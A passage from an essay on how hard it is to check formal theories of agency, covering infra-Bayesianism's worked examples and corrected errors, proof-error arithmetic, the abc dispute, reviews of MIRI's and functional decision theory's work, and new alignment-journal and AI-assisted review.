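In an hour, anyone can check the argument that leads an agent to take $5 instead of $10. Infra-Bayesianism takes far longer to check, although a bet on one coin is enough to explain its main idea.

### A bet on one coin

Suppose an agent knows only that a coin's chance of landing heads is between 0.3 and 0.6, and it wins $1 for calling the toss correctly. Calling heads guarantees expected winnings of $0.30, because the chance of heads might be as low as 0.3. Calling tails guarantees $0.40. If the agent instead tosses a fair coin of its own to decide what to call, it will be right half the time whatever the first coin's bias, which guarantees $0.50. An infra-Bayesian agent picks the option with the best worst case, so it tosses its own coin. A conventional Bayesian agent that considers every chance between 0.3 and 0.6 equally likely would give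 heads a probability of 0.45 and always call tails.

If the agent calls heads with probability $q$, its guarantee is

$$V(q)=\min_{0.3\le p\le 0.6}\big[\,qp+(1-q)(1-p)\,\big]$$

which is highest at $q=\tfrac12$.

This answer assumes that the agent's own coin is fair. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, by Appel and Kosoy (posting as Diffractor and Vanessa), doesn't assume this and gives its agents no private source of randomness. An agent that wants to randomize must use a random number generator in its environment, which might be faulty. If the generator's bias could be anything, using it guarantees only $0.30, and the agent should call tails instead. So even in the simplest case, a reader can do all the arithmetic correctly and still get the wrong answer by missing a premise.

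### What the full theory adds

The mathematics gets harder once the agent learns something. Diffractor and Vanessa give an example with a fair coin and two possible environments. The agent sees how the coin landed and then says "heads" or "tails". In the first environment, it gets 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise. In the second, it gets 0.5 if the coin landed tails, whatever it says. If the coin landed heads, it gets 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". The agent has no idea how likely each environment is. These are its two best plans:

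| Plan | First environment | Second environment | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always say "tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Say what the coin shows | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Before the toss, the agent should plan to say "tails" every time. If the coin lands heads and the agent then ignores the tails case, saying "heads" earns 1 in the first environment and 0 in the second, and saying "tails" earns the reverse. Both worst cases are 0, so the agent no longer has a reason to follow its plan. To stay consistent, it has to keep counting what the plan would have earned if the coin had landed tails, which is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 in the first environment and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 in the second. The worst case is then 0.25 for saying "heads" and 0.5 for saying "tails", as before.

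For this reason, a set of probability distributions isn't enough. The theory uses pairs $(m,b)$, where $m$ gives weights to the things that can still happen and $b$ is the expected reward from things that no longer can. For a set $H$ of these pairs, the worst-case value of a utility function $u$ is

$$\min_{(m,b)\in H}\big(m(u)+b\big)$$

where $m(u)$ is the sum of the utilities multiplied by their weights. The weights needn't add up to 1, and in intermediate steps some may be negative. An infradistribution is a set of such pairs that meets several further conditions.

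The theory uses the "Nirvana trick" to handle environments that predict what the agent will do. The agent assumes it will get an infinite reward if it ever does something the environment failed to predict. Since it plans for the worst case, it can then ignore every environment that predicts it wrongly. Another version of the trick replaces the infinite reward with the maximum ordinary reward forever, which is tidier but covers fewer problems. Kosoy has also developed a physicalist version of the theory, in which the agent has no fixed boundary with its world and forms beliefs about which computations the universe is running.

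One main result is that an agent using the update rule always sticks to the plan it would have made at the start. To check this result, a reader has to understand signed measures, the pairs, infradistributions, their expected values, the raw update, the rescaling that follows it, and belief functions, which give a set of pairs for each policy. Of these seven concepts, only signed measures are standard. The reader also needs the previous post, which builds up to a theorem relating infradistributions to ordinary probability.

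Later proofs are longer. In *Less Basic Inframeasure Theory*, Vanessa and Diffractor require readers to know the earlier post, split the proofs into eight separate sections, and warn that they did less editing than before. A later proof of a single theorem has at least eight parts, and for one condition it just refers back to *Less Basic Inframeasure Theory*.

### Errors and explanations since

Kosoy later sketched a logic for describing infra-Bayesian beliefs and warned that "there might be holes and/or redundancies in the precise definitions given here", though she was still quite confident in the overall idea. She has since added notes that the symbols for "and" and "for all" don't work as defined. Her definition of a model requires every operation to be continuous, meaning that tiny changes in the input never make the output jump, but these two operations aren't continuous on infinite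 sets. Kosoy thinks there are probably ways to fix this. This kind of error is serious because if nothing can satisfy the definition of a model, every theorem that begins "in all models" is true merely because there are no models.

The first proposition of the basic theory also contained an error. It claimed that, for a function $f$ with values between 0 and 1, $m(f)+b$ changes continuously with $m$ and $b$. A reader pointed out that this fails for $f(x)=x^{1/3}$. Suppose $m$ consists of a weight of 1,000 at the point $10^{-6}$ and a weight of −1,000 at 0. The theory measures the size of $m$ by the weight one would have to move times the distance, which here is 1,000 × 10⁻⁶ = 0.001, but $m(f)$ is 1,000 × 0.01 = 10. If the proposition were true, $m(f)$ would approach zero whenever the size of $m$ did. Instead, with weights of a million and minus a million at $10^{-12}$ and 0, the size falls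 to a millionth and $m(f)$ rises to 100.

This mistake is easy to contain because the theory only uses pairs in which $b$ is large enough to offset the negative weights, and the proposition appears to be true for those pairs. *Less Basic Inframeasure Theory* later made a larger correction, replacing the whole discussion of topology because some results in the original were wrong or used the wrong notion of closeness.

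Diffractor and Vanessa now advise newcomers to read Brittany Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* instead of their own sequence, which uses obsolete notation. But some results appear only in the old sequence, so anyone who wants to check them must also learn its notation.

The newer explanations have made parts of the theory easy to check. In one example from *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, a powerful predictor called Omega picks one of two yes-or-no questions, and Bob may bet on the answer. He wins $1.10 if he is right and loses $1 if he is wrong. Bob considers "yes" and "no" equally likely for both questions and assumes that Omega's choice tells him nothing, so he expects to gain 5 cents. But Omega asks him a question he will get wrong whenever there is one. If the two answers are independent, Bob is right about both only a quarter of the time, and his true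 expectation is

$$\tfrac14(1.10)-\tfrac34(1)=-0.475.$$

An infra-Bayesian bettor includes this possibility in her set of distributions, sees that every way of betting has a negative worst case, and declines to bet. Anyone can check this in a few minutes. But the example uses only sets of ordinary probability distributions, so it doesn't test the update rule or anything built on it.

*Infra-Exercises, Part 1* (Diffractor, Parker and Garrod, 2022) contains problems for people who want to learn enough to write their own proofs. Kosoy and Appel have also worked on narrower questions. For example, a 2024 post covers bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between options with uncertain payoffs. Learning theorists have studied bandits for decades, so they can compare the new results with ones they already know.

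One outside reader did a different sort of check and examined how strong the theorems' guarantees are. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* reviews the learning results, adds new examples of their limits, and calls the general guarantees that anyone can currently prove "pretty weak". Traps are one reason strong guarantees are hard to get. If an agent can discover that an action is ruinous only by trying it, no learning method is safe. Guarantees are easier to prove when time is divided into episodes and nothing carries over from one to the next, but few real situations are like that.

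### Why few people check

New vocabulary is the most obvious obstacle, and good explanations can remove much of it. In 2023, someone offered $500 for an explanation of infra-Bayesianism in the language of game theory. But explanations don't shorten the chain of results that a proof depends on. Anyone checking the eight-part proof must also check the result it takes from *Less Basic Inframeasure Theory* and find out whether it is among the results the developers later replaced.

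Checks also go out of date when a theory is revised. In a later note on the original introduction, its author reports being able to explain much of the theory better from scratch, and says the Nirvana trick has changed from a "weird hack" into a natural consequence of the mathematics. These are improvements, but someone who spent a month checking the old definitions would have to work out which of those checks still apply.

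Few people know enough measure theory, topology and reinforcement learning to check the work fully, and those who do usually have their own research to pursue. People who learn the theory well enough to check it often do so with its developers' help, which is sensible but makes them likely to accept the developers' unstated assumptions.

Checking a proof also earns little credit. A researcher who reads a long proof for a month and finds nothing wrong has nothing to publish. Gillen and Harwood caught the false resampling theorem only because they wanted to improve its constant. A theory that nobody else is trying to use doesn't get this kind of accidental check.

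### Sixty steps and two readers

A simple calculation shows why length matters. Suppose a proof has 60 steps, each with a 1% chance of containing an error. If the errors are independent, the chance that every step is sound is $0.99^{60}$, or about 0.55. Now suppose a reader catches 70% of the errors and the author fixes them correctly. The chance of an error in each step falls to 0.3%, and the chance that the whole proof is sound rises to about 0.83. A second reader who catches 70% of what remains raises it to 0.95. In general, with $n$ steps, an error rate of $e$ and $k$ readers who each catch a share $c$ of the errors, the chance is

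$$\big(1-e(1-c)^k\big)^n.$$

These figures overstate how much a second reader helps, because some errors are harder to see than others. Suppose half of all errors are easy and half are hard, and a reader has a 95% chance of catching each easy error and a 45% chance of catching each hard one. Each reader still catches 70% on average. But the errors that get past the first reader are mostly hard ones, so the second reader catches fewer of them. Two readers raise the chance of a sound proof to only 0.91, and it takes a third to reach 0.95. If people with a certain training can't see the hard errors at all, adding more readers with that training won't help find them.

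Errors also depend on one another, since an author who misunderstands a lemma will probably misuse it every time. If errors always affect blocks of five steps, a proof with the same average error rate has a 0.89 chance of being sound, because the errors are concentrated in fewer proofs. However, a reader who shares the misunderstanding will miss every error in the block.

The calculation also assumes that every error is in a particular step, but the resampling proof failed because it combined two techniques that each work on their own.

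A whole field can share a mistaken assumption. Topologists had found certain unusual shapes in dimensions 2, 6, 14, 30 and 62, and many of them expected the pattern to continue and built a large set of conjectures on that expectation. In 2009, Michael Hill, Michael Hopkins and Douglas Ravenel proved that no such shapes exist in dimension 254 or above. Checking the conjectures against each other would not have revealed the mistake, because they fitted together well.

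### How often published proofs are wrong

The 1% error rate is only an illustration, and nobody knows the true figure. *The Existential Risk of Math Errors* gathers the available evidence, which it acknowledges is nearly all anecdotal. Richard Hamming recalled Ralph Boas, a former editor of *Mathematical Reviews*, saying that most new results in the papers under review were true but that perhaps half the proofs were plainly wrong. A mathematician known to the computer scientist Leslie Lamport guessed an error rate of about one in 333. The two guesses differ by a factor of more than 160, perhaps because Boas included any faulty argument and the mathematician included only serious mistakes.

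Both the guesses and the better-documented cases suggest that a faulty proof often has a true conclusion. German mathematicians hired Olga Taussky-Todd to correct David Hilbert's papers for a collected edition. According to Gian-Carlo Rota, she worked for three years and repaired every paper but one without major changes to the theorems. The exception was a supposed proof of the continuum hypothesis, a claim about the sizes of infinite sets. Isaac Newton gave two arguments for the same answer to a probability problem. One was entirely wrong, and readers missed the mistake for more than 250 years.

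An error in a proof can go unnoticed when the conclusion is true, because nobody will find a counterexample. But false conclusions can also survive for a long time. In 1908, Josip Plemelj published a solution to Hilbert's 21st problem, which asks whether differential equations with certain properties always exist. He died in 1967 still believing his solution was correct, and Andrei Bolibruch found a counterexample in 1989.

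*The Existential Risk of Math Errors* suggests that mathematicians have a trained sense of which statements are true, even when they can't write down a correct proof. This is plausible, but less reassuring for formal theories of agency, because that sense comes from years of working with familiar objects, and an author who has just invented infradistributions has had little time to develop it. The anecdotes are also biased towards results that people cared about enough to re-examine, and nobody knows how many forgotten theorems are false.

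### The abc dispute

Shinichi Mochizuki's work on the abc conjecture is the best-known case in which expert reading failed to settle whether a proof was correct. The conjecture concerns whole numbers with no common factor that satisfy $a+b=c$. It compares $c$ with the product of the different primes that divide $a$, $b$ or $c$. For 3 + 125 = 128, those primes are 2, 3 and 5, and their product, 30, is much smaller than 128. The conjecture is that such cases are rare. More exactly, for any fixed power greater than 1, only finitely many triples have a $c$ larger than the product raised to that power.

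In 2012, Mochizuki, a respected number theorist in Kyoto, posted four papers that claimed to prove the abc conjecture. They ran to about 500 pages, used many terms he had invented, and relied on his own earlier work. Most number theorists couldn't follow them. In March 2018, Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix spent about a week in Kyoto discussing the proof with him. Scholze and Stix concluded that it had a gap at Corollary 3.12 of the third paper, and that no small change would repair it.

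Mochizuki's proof uses many copies of the same mathematical objects. Scholze and Stix argued that once one consistently tracks how the copies correspond, the crucial inequality gives no useful information. Mochizuki answered that they had simplified his theory by treating different copies as the same, and that the proof depended on keeping them distinct. A journal published the papers in 2021, but Scholze, Stix and many other number theorists remained unconvinced.

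Reading narrowed the dispute over Mochizuki's 500-page proof of the abc conjecture to one corollary. It couldn't settle the dispute because the two sides disagreed about whether the simplified objects were still the ones in the proof. Looking for a counterexample to the conjecture probably wouldn't settle it either, because the conjecture could be true even if the proof is wrong, and most number theorists expect that it is true.

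### Choosing what to audit

There aren't enough qualified readers for every dense theory, and language models now write proofs faster than people can check them. It is tempting to start with whichever theory looks most likely to be wrong, but the consequences of an error matter as much as its probability. A rough estimate of what an audit is worth is

$$P(\text{serious error})\times P(\text{the audit finds it})\times(\text{work saved}).$$

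Suppose one theory has a 40% chance of a serious error and a single three-month project depends on it. Another has a 10% chance, but 20 such projects depend on it. If an audit finds 70% of serious errors, auditing the first theory saves 0.4 × 0.7 × 3 = 0.84 months of work on average, and auditing the second saves 0.1 × 0.7 × 20 × 3 = 4.2 months. If each audit takes two months, only the second saves more time than it takes.

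For infra-Bayesianism, a good place to start an audit is the update rule and the theorem relating infradistributions to ordinary probability, since so much of the theory uses them. Auditing Kosoy's logic can wait until she has repaired its definitions. It also helps if the developers promise not to change a set of definitions for a year, so that the audit isn't obsolete before it is finished.

A reader can try quicker tests before spending months on a proof. One is to work through small numerical cases, and the cube-root example required only a well-chosen function. Another is to check whether the same argument would also prove something false. For decades, mathematicians published proofs of the Jacobian conjecture, which says that polynomial maps of a certain kind can always be reversed. In the 1960s, Anatoli Vitushkin constructed a similar but non-polynomial map that can't be reversed.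 His example refuted every proof known at the time.

If a theory passes these tests, its developers may be able to identify the few results that everything else depends on and state them in terms that outsiders know. A reader can then audit those results without learning the whole theory. If the developers can't do this, an audit will take much more work, and other researchers have good reason to wait for one before building on the theory.

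## What peer review has and has not caught

Peer review gives people a reason to read work they would otherwise skip. Funders can commission reviews, journals can request them as a professional courtesy, and some new venues pay for them. Some of reviewers' objections concern correctness, meaning whether the theorems are true and the proofs valid. Others concern adequacy, including whether a theorem supports the paper's ordinary-language claims. Many concern importance, or whether the result was worth proving. Reviewers can therefore reject a paper without finding an error or accept one without looking for errors.

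### A funder's reviewers

In 2016, the grantmaker Open Philanthropy was deciding how much money to give the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It found MIRI's research unusually hard to assess, so it asked for five of MIRI's best recent results and recruited people to review them. At its request, the selection leaned towards work by newer staff, because Open Philanthropy wanted to know what another new hire might achieve.

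One paper described how the proof assistant HOL could reason about its own proofs. Another gave a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that respects the logical relations between them. For example, if two statements are known to exclude each other, their probabilities never add up to more than 1. A third paper covered predicting outcomes when the answers may arrive after very long delays, and an unfinished draft covered approximation algorithms. The remaining result was logical induction, which MIRI hadn't written up yet and wanted to keep confidential.

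Four technical advisers (Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei) and eight outside academics took part in the review. Two advisers and two academics read each written paper, except that only one academic read the HOL paper because people with the right background were hard to find. Logical induction had no outside reviewers. Christiano and Daniel Dewey, a program officer at Open Philanthropy, reviewed it after seeing a presentation. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research agenda, and the advisers and staff then met for a day to compare impressions.

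The funder's advisers judged MIRI's work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". The HOL paper was an exception, since its outside reviewer thought relatively few computer scientists could have written it. The funder compared the results as a whole to what a bright graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. The advisers also doubted that solving the problems MIRI was working on was crucial to making advanced AI safe, especially if such AI arrived within 20 years and came from deep learning.

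These are mostly judgements of importance, which is largely what the funder asked for. Soares (2016), *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, reproduces an email that asked the outside reviewers to assess how reasonable the arguments were and how novel, difficult and significant the results were. The email didn't list the validity of the proofs, unless that came under the reasonableness of the arguments.

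One outside reviewer checked the proofs and found gaps in the paper on delayed outcomes. The main theorem depended on a lemma whose proof used a bound on the probability that a total exceeds a given number. The bound requires that number to be fixed in advance, but the proof applied it to a random number. For example, the chance of getting at least nine heads in ten tosses of a fair coin is 11/1,024, or about 1%. But if someone sets the threshold after the tosses, at the number of heads that came up, the chance of reaching it is 100%.

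The proof also treated certain quantities as if they held no information about the future. Their definitions used the length of a sequence that the algorithm selects, and the reviewer pointed out that this length might depend on later observations. The reviewer concluded that the paper had not established its results, but suspected that its authors could fix the proof with considerable effort.

Soares, then MIRI's executive director, agreed that the proof was "a bit lax". His colleague Jessica Taylor posted notes confirming that the quantities depend only on earlier observations, and the team added these clarifications to the paper. Soares's reply doesn't mention the random threshold, though the reviewer had already suggested a remedy for it. The reviewer had therefore found missing steps in the proof rather than a false theorem. Soares had written beforehand that he would be "quite surprised"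 if reviewers found serious technical flaws.

There is little direct evidence on how often referees check proofs, and this case isn't encouraging. Soares answered three reviews of the paper, and in the passages he quotes, only one review mentions the gaps. Journal review doesn't reliably catch such errors either. Li and Vitányi's false claim about Solomonoff's predictor appeared in their textbook and, three years later, in a journal article.

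The reviewer who found the gaps also raised a mistaken objection, asking why the paper hadn't used a standard method that gives more weight to whichever predictors have done best so far. Soares replied that the paper includes an example in which this method fails, because by the end of the run it predicts the outcomes of fair coin flips with near certainty. Careful reviewers make mistakes too, so authors need a chance to reply.

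Several other comments concerned adequacy. A MIRI blog post had said that the axioms of probability require a probability of 0 or 1 for any statement that someone could in principle deduce. One of the funder's advisers pointed out that this is true only of distributions that respect all the logical relations between statements. Soares accepted the point. An adviser also noted that a reasoner can meet a guarantee about its eventual beliefs and still be certain today of something unproved, as long as it corrects itself after more computation. Logical induction has the same weakness.

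An outside reviewer questioned MIRI's claim that its algorithm eventually assigns the right probabilities to every predictable subsequence of observations. Soares thought the reviewer had partly misunderstood the set-up, but he explained that the guarantee applies only when the algorithm has access to a predictor that is already the best possible for that subsequence. A reader of the original claim could easily have missed that condition.

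Before the reviews began, Soares had estimated how the outside reviewers would respond to each paper:

| Paper | "Bad" | "Meh" | "Good" | Overall response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities that respect logic | 20% | 60% | 20% | Nontrivial but unimpressive |
| Delayed outcomes | 35% | 57% | 8% | Nontrivial but unimpressive |
| Approximation algorithms | 40% | 35% | 25% | Very mixed |
| HOL | 25% | 65% | 10% | Technically impressive |

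He correctly predicted that reviewers would generally be unenthusiastic, but the paper that most impressed its reviewer was one he had given only a 10% chance of a good response. His successful predictions don't show that the reviewers were wrong about the work. As Open Philanthropy observed, MIRI expected reviewers to be unimpressed whether or not it had made substantial progress, so their lukewarm response couldn't show whether it had.

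Soares agreed that neither the paper on logical relations nor the one on delayed outcomes was very interesting alone. MIRI was interested because the obvious ways of achieving the two aims were incompatible, and its attempts to combine them had led to logical induction. The outside reviewers assessed the two papers while that result was still confidential. Their low opinion of each paper was reasonable, but it was a poor guide to the value of the whole line of work.

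### One enthusiastic reviewer

Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 rather than the $1.5 million a year for two years that it would have considered if it had wanted MIRI to grow as fast as possible. It was unsure of its own assessment, thought MIRI had done valuable early work in drawing attention to AI risk, and wanted to compensate MIRI's staff for the time they spent on the review.

In 2017, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years. A major reason was a very positive review of logical induction by a machine learning researcher who had an outstanding reputation in the field and an interest in AI safety. The funder had not previously found anyone with comparable credentials who was as excited about MIRI's technical work. It had also made more grants in AI safety by then, so it worried less that a large one would look like a special endorsement of MIRI. On balance, its advisers'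 views still left it sceptical.

A single favourable review is weak evidence of what experts in general think, especially when someone has been looking for one. Suppose one in five qualified readers would be enthusiastic about a result. If a funder asks two qualified readers, there is a 36% chance that at least one will be enthusiastic. If it asks eight about the same result, the chance is 83%.

Open Philanthropy concluded that the research had a "nontrivial chance" of turning out to be extremely valuable, not that most experts would admire it. One excellent researcher's enthusiasm is reasonable evidence for that conclusion. It would be much weaker evidence that the proofs were correct, because a reader can recognise a promising idea from the definitions and main theorems without checking every lemma.

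### The referee's report on functional decision theory

Philosophers know functional decision theory mainly through Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, which has no long proofs to check. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed the paper for a philosophy journal and later published much of his report in *On Functional Decision Theory*. He had recommended letting Yudkowsky and Soares resubmit after major revisions, but the editors rejected the paper because it had already been revised once and still had serious problems.

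Schwarz thinks that some of the theory's recommendations are "insane", but he didn't count that against the paper, because published papers rarely convince him either. He wanted a significant point, clear writing, proper use of earlier work and coherent arguments, and he thought the paper had only the first of these.

His first complaint was that Yudkowsky and Soares alternated between two questions. Suppose you face two transparent boxes. The left one holds $1,000. The right one holds $1 million if a reliable but fallible demon predicted that you would take only the right box, and is empty otherwise. You can see that the right box is empty. A causal decision theorist takes both boxes and gets $1,000, while functional decision theory recommends taking only the empty one.

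Parts of the paper defend taking only the right box by claiming that you would get a million if you did. Schwarz objected that this is false on any ordinary reading, because you would get an empty box. Other parts argue that if functional decision theory recommended taking one box, the demon would probably have foreseen it and put in the million. Schwarz advised Yudkowsky and Soares to use only this second argument.

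That version requires supposing that a decision procedure recommends something other than what it does, which is a mathematical falsehood, because its recommendation in a given case is a mathematical fact. Mathematicians suppose falsehoods in proofs by contradiction, but there a false assumption implies anything. By that standard, if the theory recommended taking both boxes, the right box would be empty and would also contain a million dollars. Yudkowsky and Soares had named this problem as their main open question. A closely related difficulty arises in the five-and-ten problem, where the agent also needs a kind of "if" under which a false assumption does not imply everything.

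In his report, Schwarz also challenged Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that a theorem proved by the philosopher James Joyce could easily be adapted to their theory. The theorem derives causal decision theory from conditions on an agent's preferences and beliefs, and Schwarz wrote that their theory seems to violate the first two. Those conditions require that when an agent supposes it will do something, its probabilities stay consistent and it is certain of doing that thing. Their theory can require an agent to suppose a mathematical falsehood, which probably makes its probabilities inconsistent. An agent may also favour refusing to pay blackmailers because they will then leave it alone, in which case it never gets to refuse and so can't be certain of refusing. Schwarz found this problem by comparing the claim with the theorem's conditions, much as Thornley did with claims about coherence.

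He also complained that the paper doesn't cite similar proposals by Justin Fisher and David Gauthier and that it misstates what rival theories recommend. These are ordinary referee comments, and a revision could have dealt with most of them.

Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that their agents "outperform" others is harder to repair. In one of Schwarz's examples, a man is deciding whether to have children. He knows that having them would make him miserable, but his father probably faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory recommended not having children, the man might never have been born, so it recommends having them, even though he will be miserable. A causal decision theorist in his position stays childless and happy.

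A defender can reply that both sons in this comparison have the same father. Suppose a happy life is worth 10, a miserable one 1 and never existing 0. In a family where everyone follows functional decision theory, each generation gets 1. In a family of causal decision theorists, the first to face the choice gets 10 and nobody comes after him. Which theory does better depends on whether we compare individuals or families, and the paper doesn't settle that.

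One commenter on Schwarz's post argued that if predictions are perfect, most of the cases in which functional agents do worse are impossible. Schwarz replied that the predictors in his cases are only very reliable, so those cases can occur. He accepted that selfish functional agents often do better on average across a population, but thought a better test was to compare how agents do in a wide range of situations, however they got into them. He admitted that he couldn't prove this to someone who disagreed.

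### Bomb

In 2019, the philosopher Will MacAskill published *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* on an internet forum. In his best-known example, Bomb, you choose between two open boxes. You can see a bomb in the left one, which will burn you to death if you take that box. The right one is empty, but taking it costs $100. A predictor, now long dead, simulated you and put the bomb in the left box only if she predicted that you would take the right one. She was wrong once in a trillion trillion cases. She left a note saying she predicted you would take the right box.

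According to MacAskill, functional decision theory requires you to take the left box and burn, because if your decision procedure chose left, the predictor would almost certainly have put nothing in that box. He thinks any acceptable theory must obey a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, which is to choose the best option when you know exactly what each one will bring.

Abram Demski, a co-author of *Embedded Agency*, defended the recommendation using the related updateless decision theory. An updateless agent chooses the policy with the highest expected utility according to the probabilities it had before it saw anything. Let $D$ be the cost of burning to death, in dollars. The expected costs of the two policies are

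$$\text{left: } 10^{-24}D \qquad\qquad \text{right: about } \$100.$$

Taking the left box is the better policy unless death is worse than losing $10^{26}$ dollars. Demski argued that anyone who poses a decision problem should also explain how agents come to face it, and then judge the agents by how they do across that whole process. Most agents who would take the left box never see a bomb.

MacAskill had already objected to using earlier probabilities. Suppose you used to think you preferred avocado sandwiches to hummus, but have since tasted both and prefer hummus. He argued that if your choice is judged by your earlier beliefs, you should choose avocado. Demski answered that the policy with the highest expected utility is "choose whichever I turn out to like", which leads to hummus. This answer works for sandwiches because following the best policy and acting on the latest information lead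 to the same choice. In Bomb, they lead to different choices, so the disagreement remains.

Another commenter noticed that MacAskill hadn't specified what the simulated person sees. If the simulated person sees no bomb, someone who does see one knows the predictor has made a mistake, and an updateless agent takes the right-hand box, as common sense suggests. The example is a problem for the theory only if the simulated person sees a bomb too.

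MacAskill's other objections use less odd situations. In one, a predictor does better than chance just by knowing that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. She isn't running your decision procedure, so functional decision theory would apparently tell you to take both boxes. Demski suggested accepting this result, but MacAskill thought it removed much of the motivation for the theory, whose appeal came partly from its advice to take one box. He also argued that as a predictor gradually becomes more sophisticated, the theory's advice must suddenly switch at some point because of a tiny physical change.

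He also doubted that there is always a fact about whether two machines run the same procedure. A foreign calculator might show a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. If the sign means the same there as it does here, that calculator computes the negative of each answer. If it means the opposite, the two calculators compute the same thing, though neither machine is any different.

Demski conceded that functional decision theory was vague, partly on purpose, because the name was meant to cover a family of theories. The vagueness makes the theory harder to refute, but it also supports the referee's decision to ask for revisions. The disagreement over Bomb is different because both sides can do the same calculation and agree on the answer. They disagree about whether a decision theory should judge single acts or whole policies, and no referee could settle that by reading more carefully.

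### Paid reviews and public summaries

Yudkowsky and Soares claimed that their theory does best in all "fair" problems, and both philosophers complained that the paper didn't define fairness adequately. Demski later tried to define fairness in a paper for the second proceedings of ILIAD, a conference for theoretical work on AI alignment. Roughly, a decision problem is unfair if it punishes an agent for something other than its decisions.

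According to *Proceedings of ILIAD* (2025), the first issue contained nine workshop papers and took more than eight months to appear. Each author had to review two randomly chosen submissions, so people often reviewed work outside their expertise. Learning from this, the organisers offered about $200 for a useful review and $400 for an excellent one for the second issue. They also offered $100 to one reviewer of each accepted paper to write a "reviewer abstract", a public summary of the paper's contents, strengths and weaknesses.

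The theorems in Demski's paper concern when an updateless agent will never strictly prefer to modify itself. Daniel Herrmann, who wrote the paper's abstract, warned readers that the theorems rely on strong assumptions, such as that copies of the agent can recognise one another and coordinate. He added that the framework suits updateless theories better than their rivals, which limits its use as a neutral test between them. Most of these comments are about adequacy, and a reader who knew only that the paper had been accepted would have missed them.

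The same group has since founded a journal. *An alignment journal coming soon* promised paid reviews that carry the reviewers' names, along with summaries written by reviewers. A later post by the Alignment Journal gives one possible pay scale: $100 plus $20 a page, doubled for an excellent review, with $100 for each week before a four-week deadline and $300 for writing the reviewer abstract. An excellent review of a 20-page paper, finished two weeks early and chosen for the abstract, would earn

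$$2\times(100+20\times20)+2\times100+300=\$1{,}500.$$

The page count that the Alignment Journal uses to set reviewer pay excludes appendices, where theoretical papers often put their proofs. For a paper with 15 pages of text and 60 pages of proofs in appendices, a standard review submitted on the deadline would earn $400. If the proofs take 60 hours to check, the reviewer earns less than $7 an hour, and a reviewer who skips them earns the same amount unless the editor notices. The journal has said that it may adjust the page count for papers with long appendices, and it will probably have to do so for papers on formal theories of agency.

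The Alignment Journal will keep reviewers anonymous while they discuss a paper and will publish their names by default if it accepts the paper. It admits that a reviewer could still unfairly get a good paper rejected without anyone finding out. Only accepted papers will get reviewer abstracts, so a report like Schwarz's, on a paper that the editors rejected, would become public only if the reviewer chose to post it, as Schwarz did.

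The Alignment Journal judges submissions on correctness, insight and value to other researchers. It particularly invites counterexamples, refutations of published results, and accounts of failed attempts at formalisation. Publishing such work could give people who find errors some of the credit they now lack, but it won't help people who check a proof and find no errors.

The journal announced in *An alignment journal coming soon* covers decision theory, agent foundations and moral philosophy. A reader of the post who asked whether it would take very abstract philosophy acknowledged that reviewers would find such work especially hard to judge. In a decision problem like Bomb, for example, reviewers can check what a theory recommends but may never agree on whether the recommendation is absurd.

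Jess Riedel and Dan MacKinlay manage the Alignment Journal, and eight senior editors make its scholarly decisions. One of them, Vanessa Kosoy, co-developed infra-Bayesianism. The seven advisers include Paul Christiano, who also advised the 2016 funder. This overlap is hard to avoid in such a small field, but it means the journal will need outsiders to review its editors' theories. It plans to recruit reviewers from neighbouring disciplines and may ask an adviser to hear complaints about its editors. When the journal announced its board in 2026, it was just starting to invite papers and planned to open submissions to everyone in October, so it has no record to judge yet.

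### AI reviewers

AI tools could do some of the proof checking that people skip. The Alignment Journal summarises the largest trial of AI review so far, at the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. Each of the 22,977 papers that went to full review received one AI review alongside its human reviews. The AI reviews took less than a day to produce and cost under $1 a paper. In a survey with 5,834 responses, participants rated them above the human reviews on six of nine measures. The AI reviews had their biggest lead in finding technical errors, at 0.67 points on a scale from −2 to 2.

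The survey measured opinions, though, and an author or reviewer may be impressed by an "error" that isn't one. Participants also thought the AI reviews contained more technical errors of their own and overemphasized minor points. Their most common complaint was poor judgement of a paper's novelty and significance. About half of the human reviewers said the AI had missed things a person would catch, and only 13.8% said it had changed their evaluation.

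In a more objective test, the organisers had a language model insert errors into 120 papers that the conference had accepted the year before, which produced 783 altered versions. The full review system found the inserted error an average of 21 percentage points more often than a single request to a language model did, so the design of the system matters. However, an inserted error is probably easier to find than an author's misunderstanding that runs through a whole proof.

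The Alignment Journal plans to start by using AI to find problems that an editor can confirm by reading a paragraph or two. It may also buy a more detailed AI report for about $30 a paper, which reviewers will see only after submitting their own, so that it doesn't influence what they look for. These checks should help catch bad algebra and misquoted lemmas, but they will help less with judging whether a definition is adequate.

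### Open comment threads

Much of the work on formal theories of agency has appeared on forums where anyone can comment. The founders of the Alignment Forum expected in 2018 that an online forum would provide faster and more thorough peer review than a journal (quoted in an encyclopedia entry by Pablo, 2022). They were right about speed. Gillen and Harwood posted their counterexample to the resampling theorem about two months after the proof appeared, while the first ILIAD proceedings took more than eight months to publish papers that already existed.

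The Alignment Journal argues that forum posts often get no deep expert review unless they are extremely popular. Popularity is also a poor guide to which posts need checking, since more people can argue about a thought experiment with a bomb in a box than about the mathematics of infradistributions. Functional decision theory has attracted years of objections and replies, but the correction of infra-Bayesianism's first proposition depended on a single reader.

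An editor can make sure that someone with suitable training reads a neglected paper. But careful reading by capable people can still fail, as it did with the resampling theorem.

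## Independent replication by second proofs, programs and experiments

Researchers replicate an experiment by running it again, because chance or a faulty instrument may have produced the first result. Repeating a proof tells them much less, because a proof involves no chance and anyone who copies its steps also copies its mistakes. For example, an appendix to *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) repeats an eleven-year-old proof that two programs will cooperate. This is convenient for readers but hardly makes the conclusion more certain.

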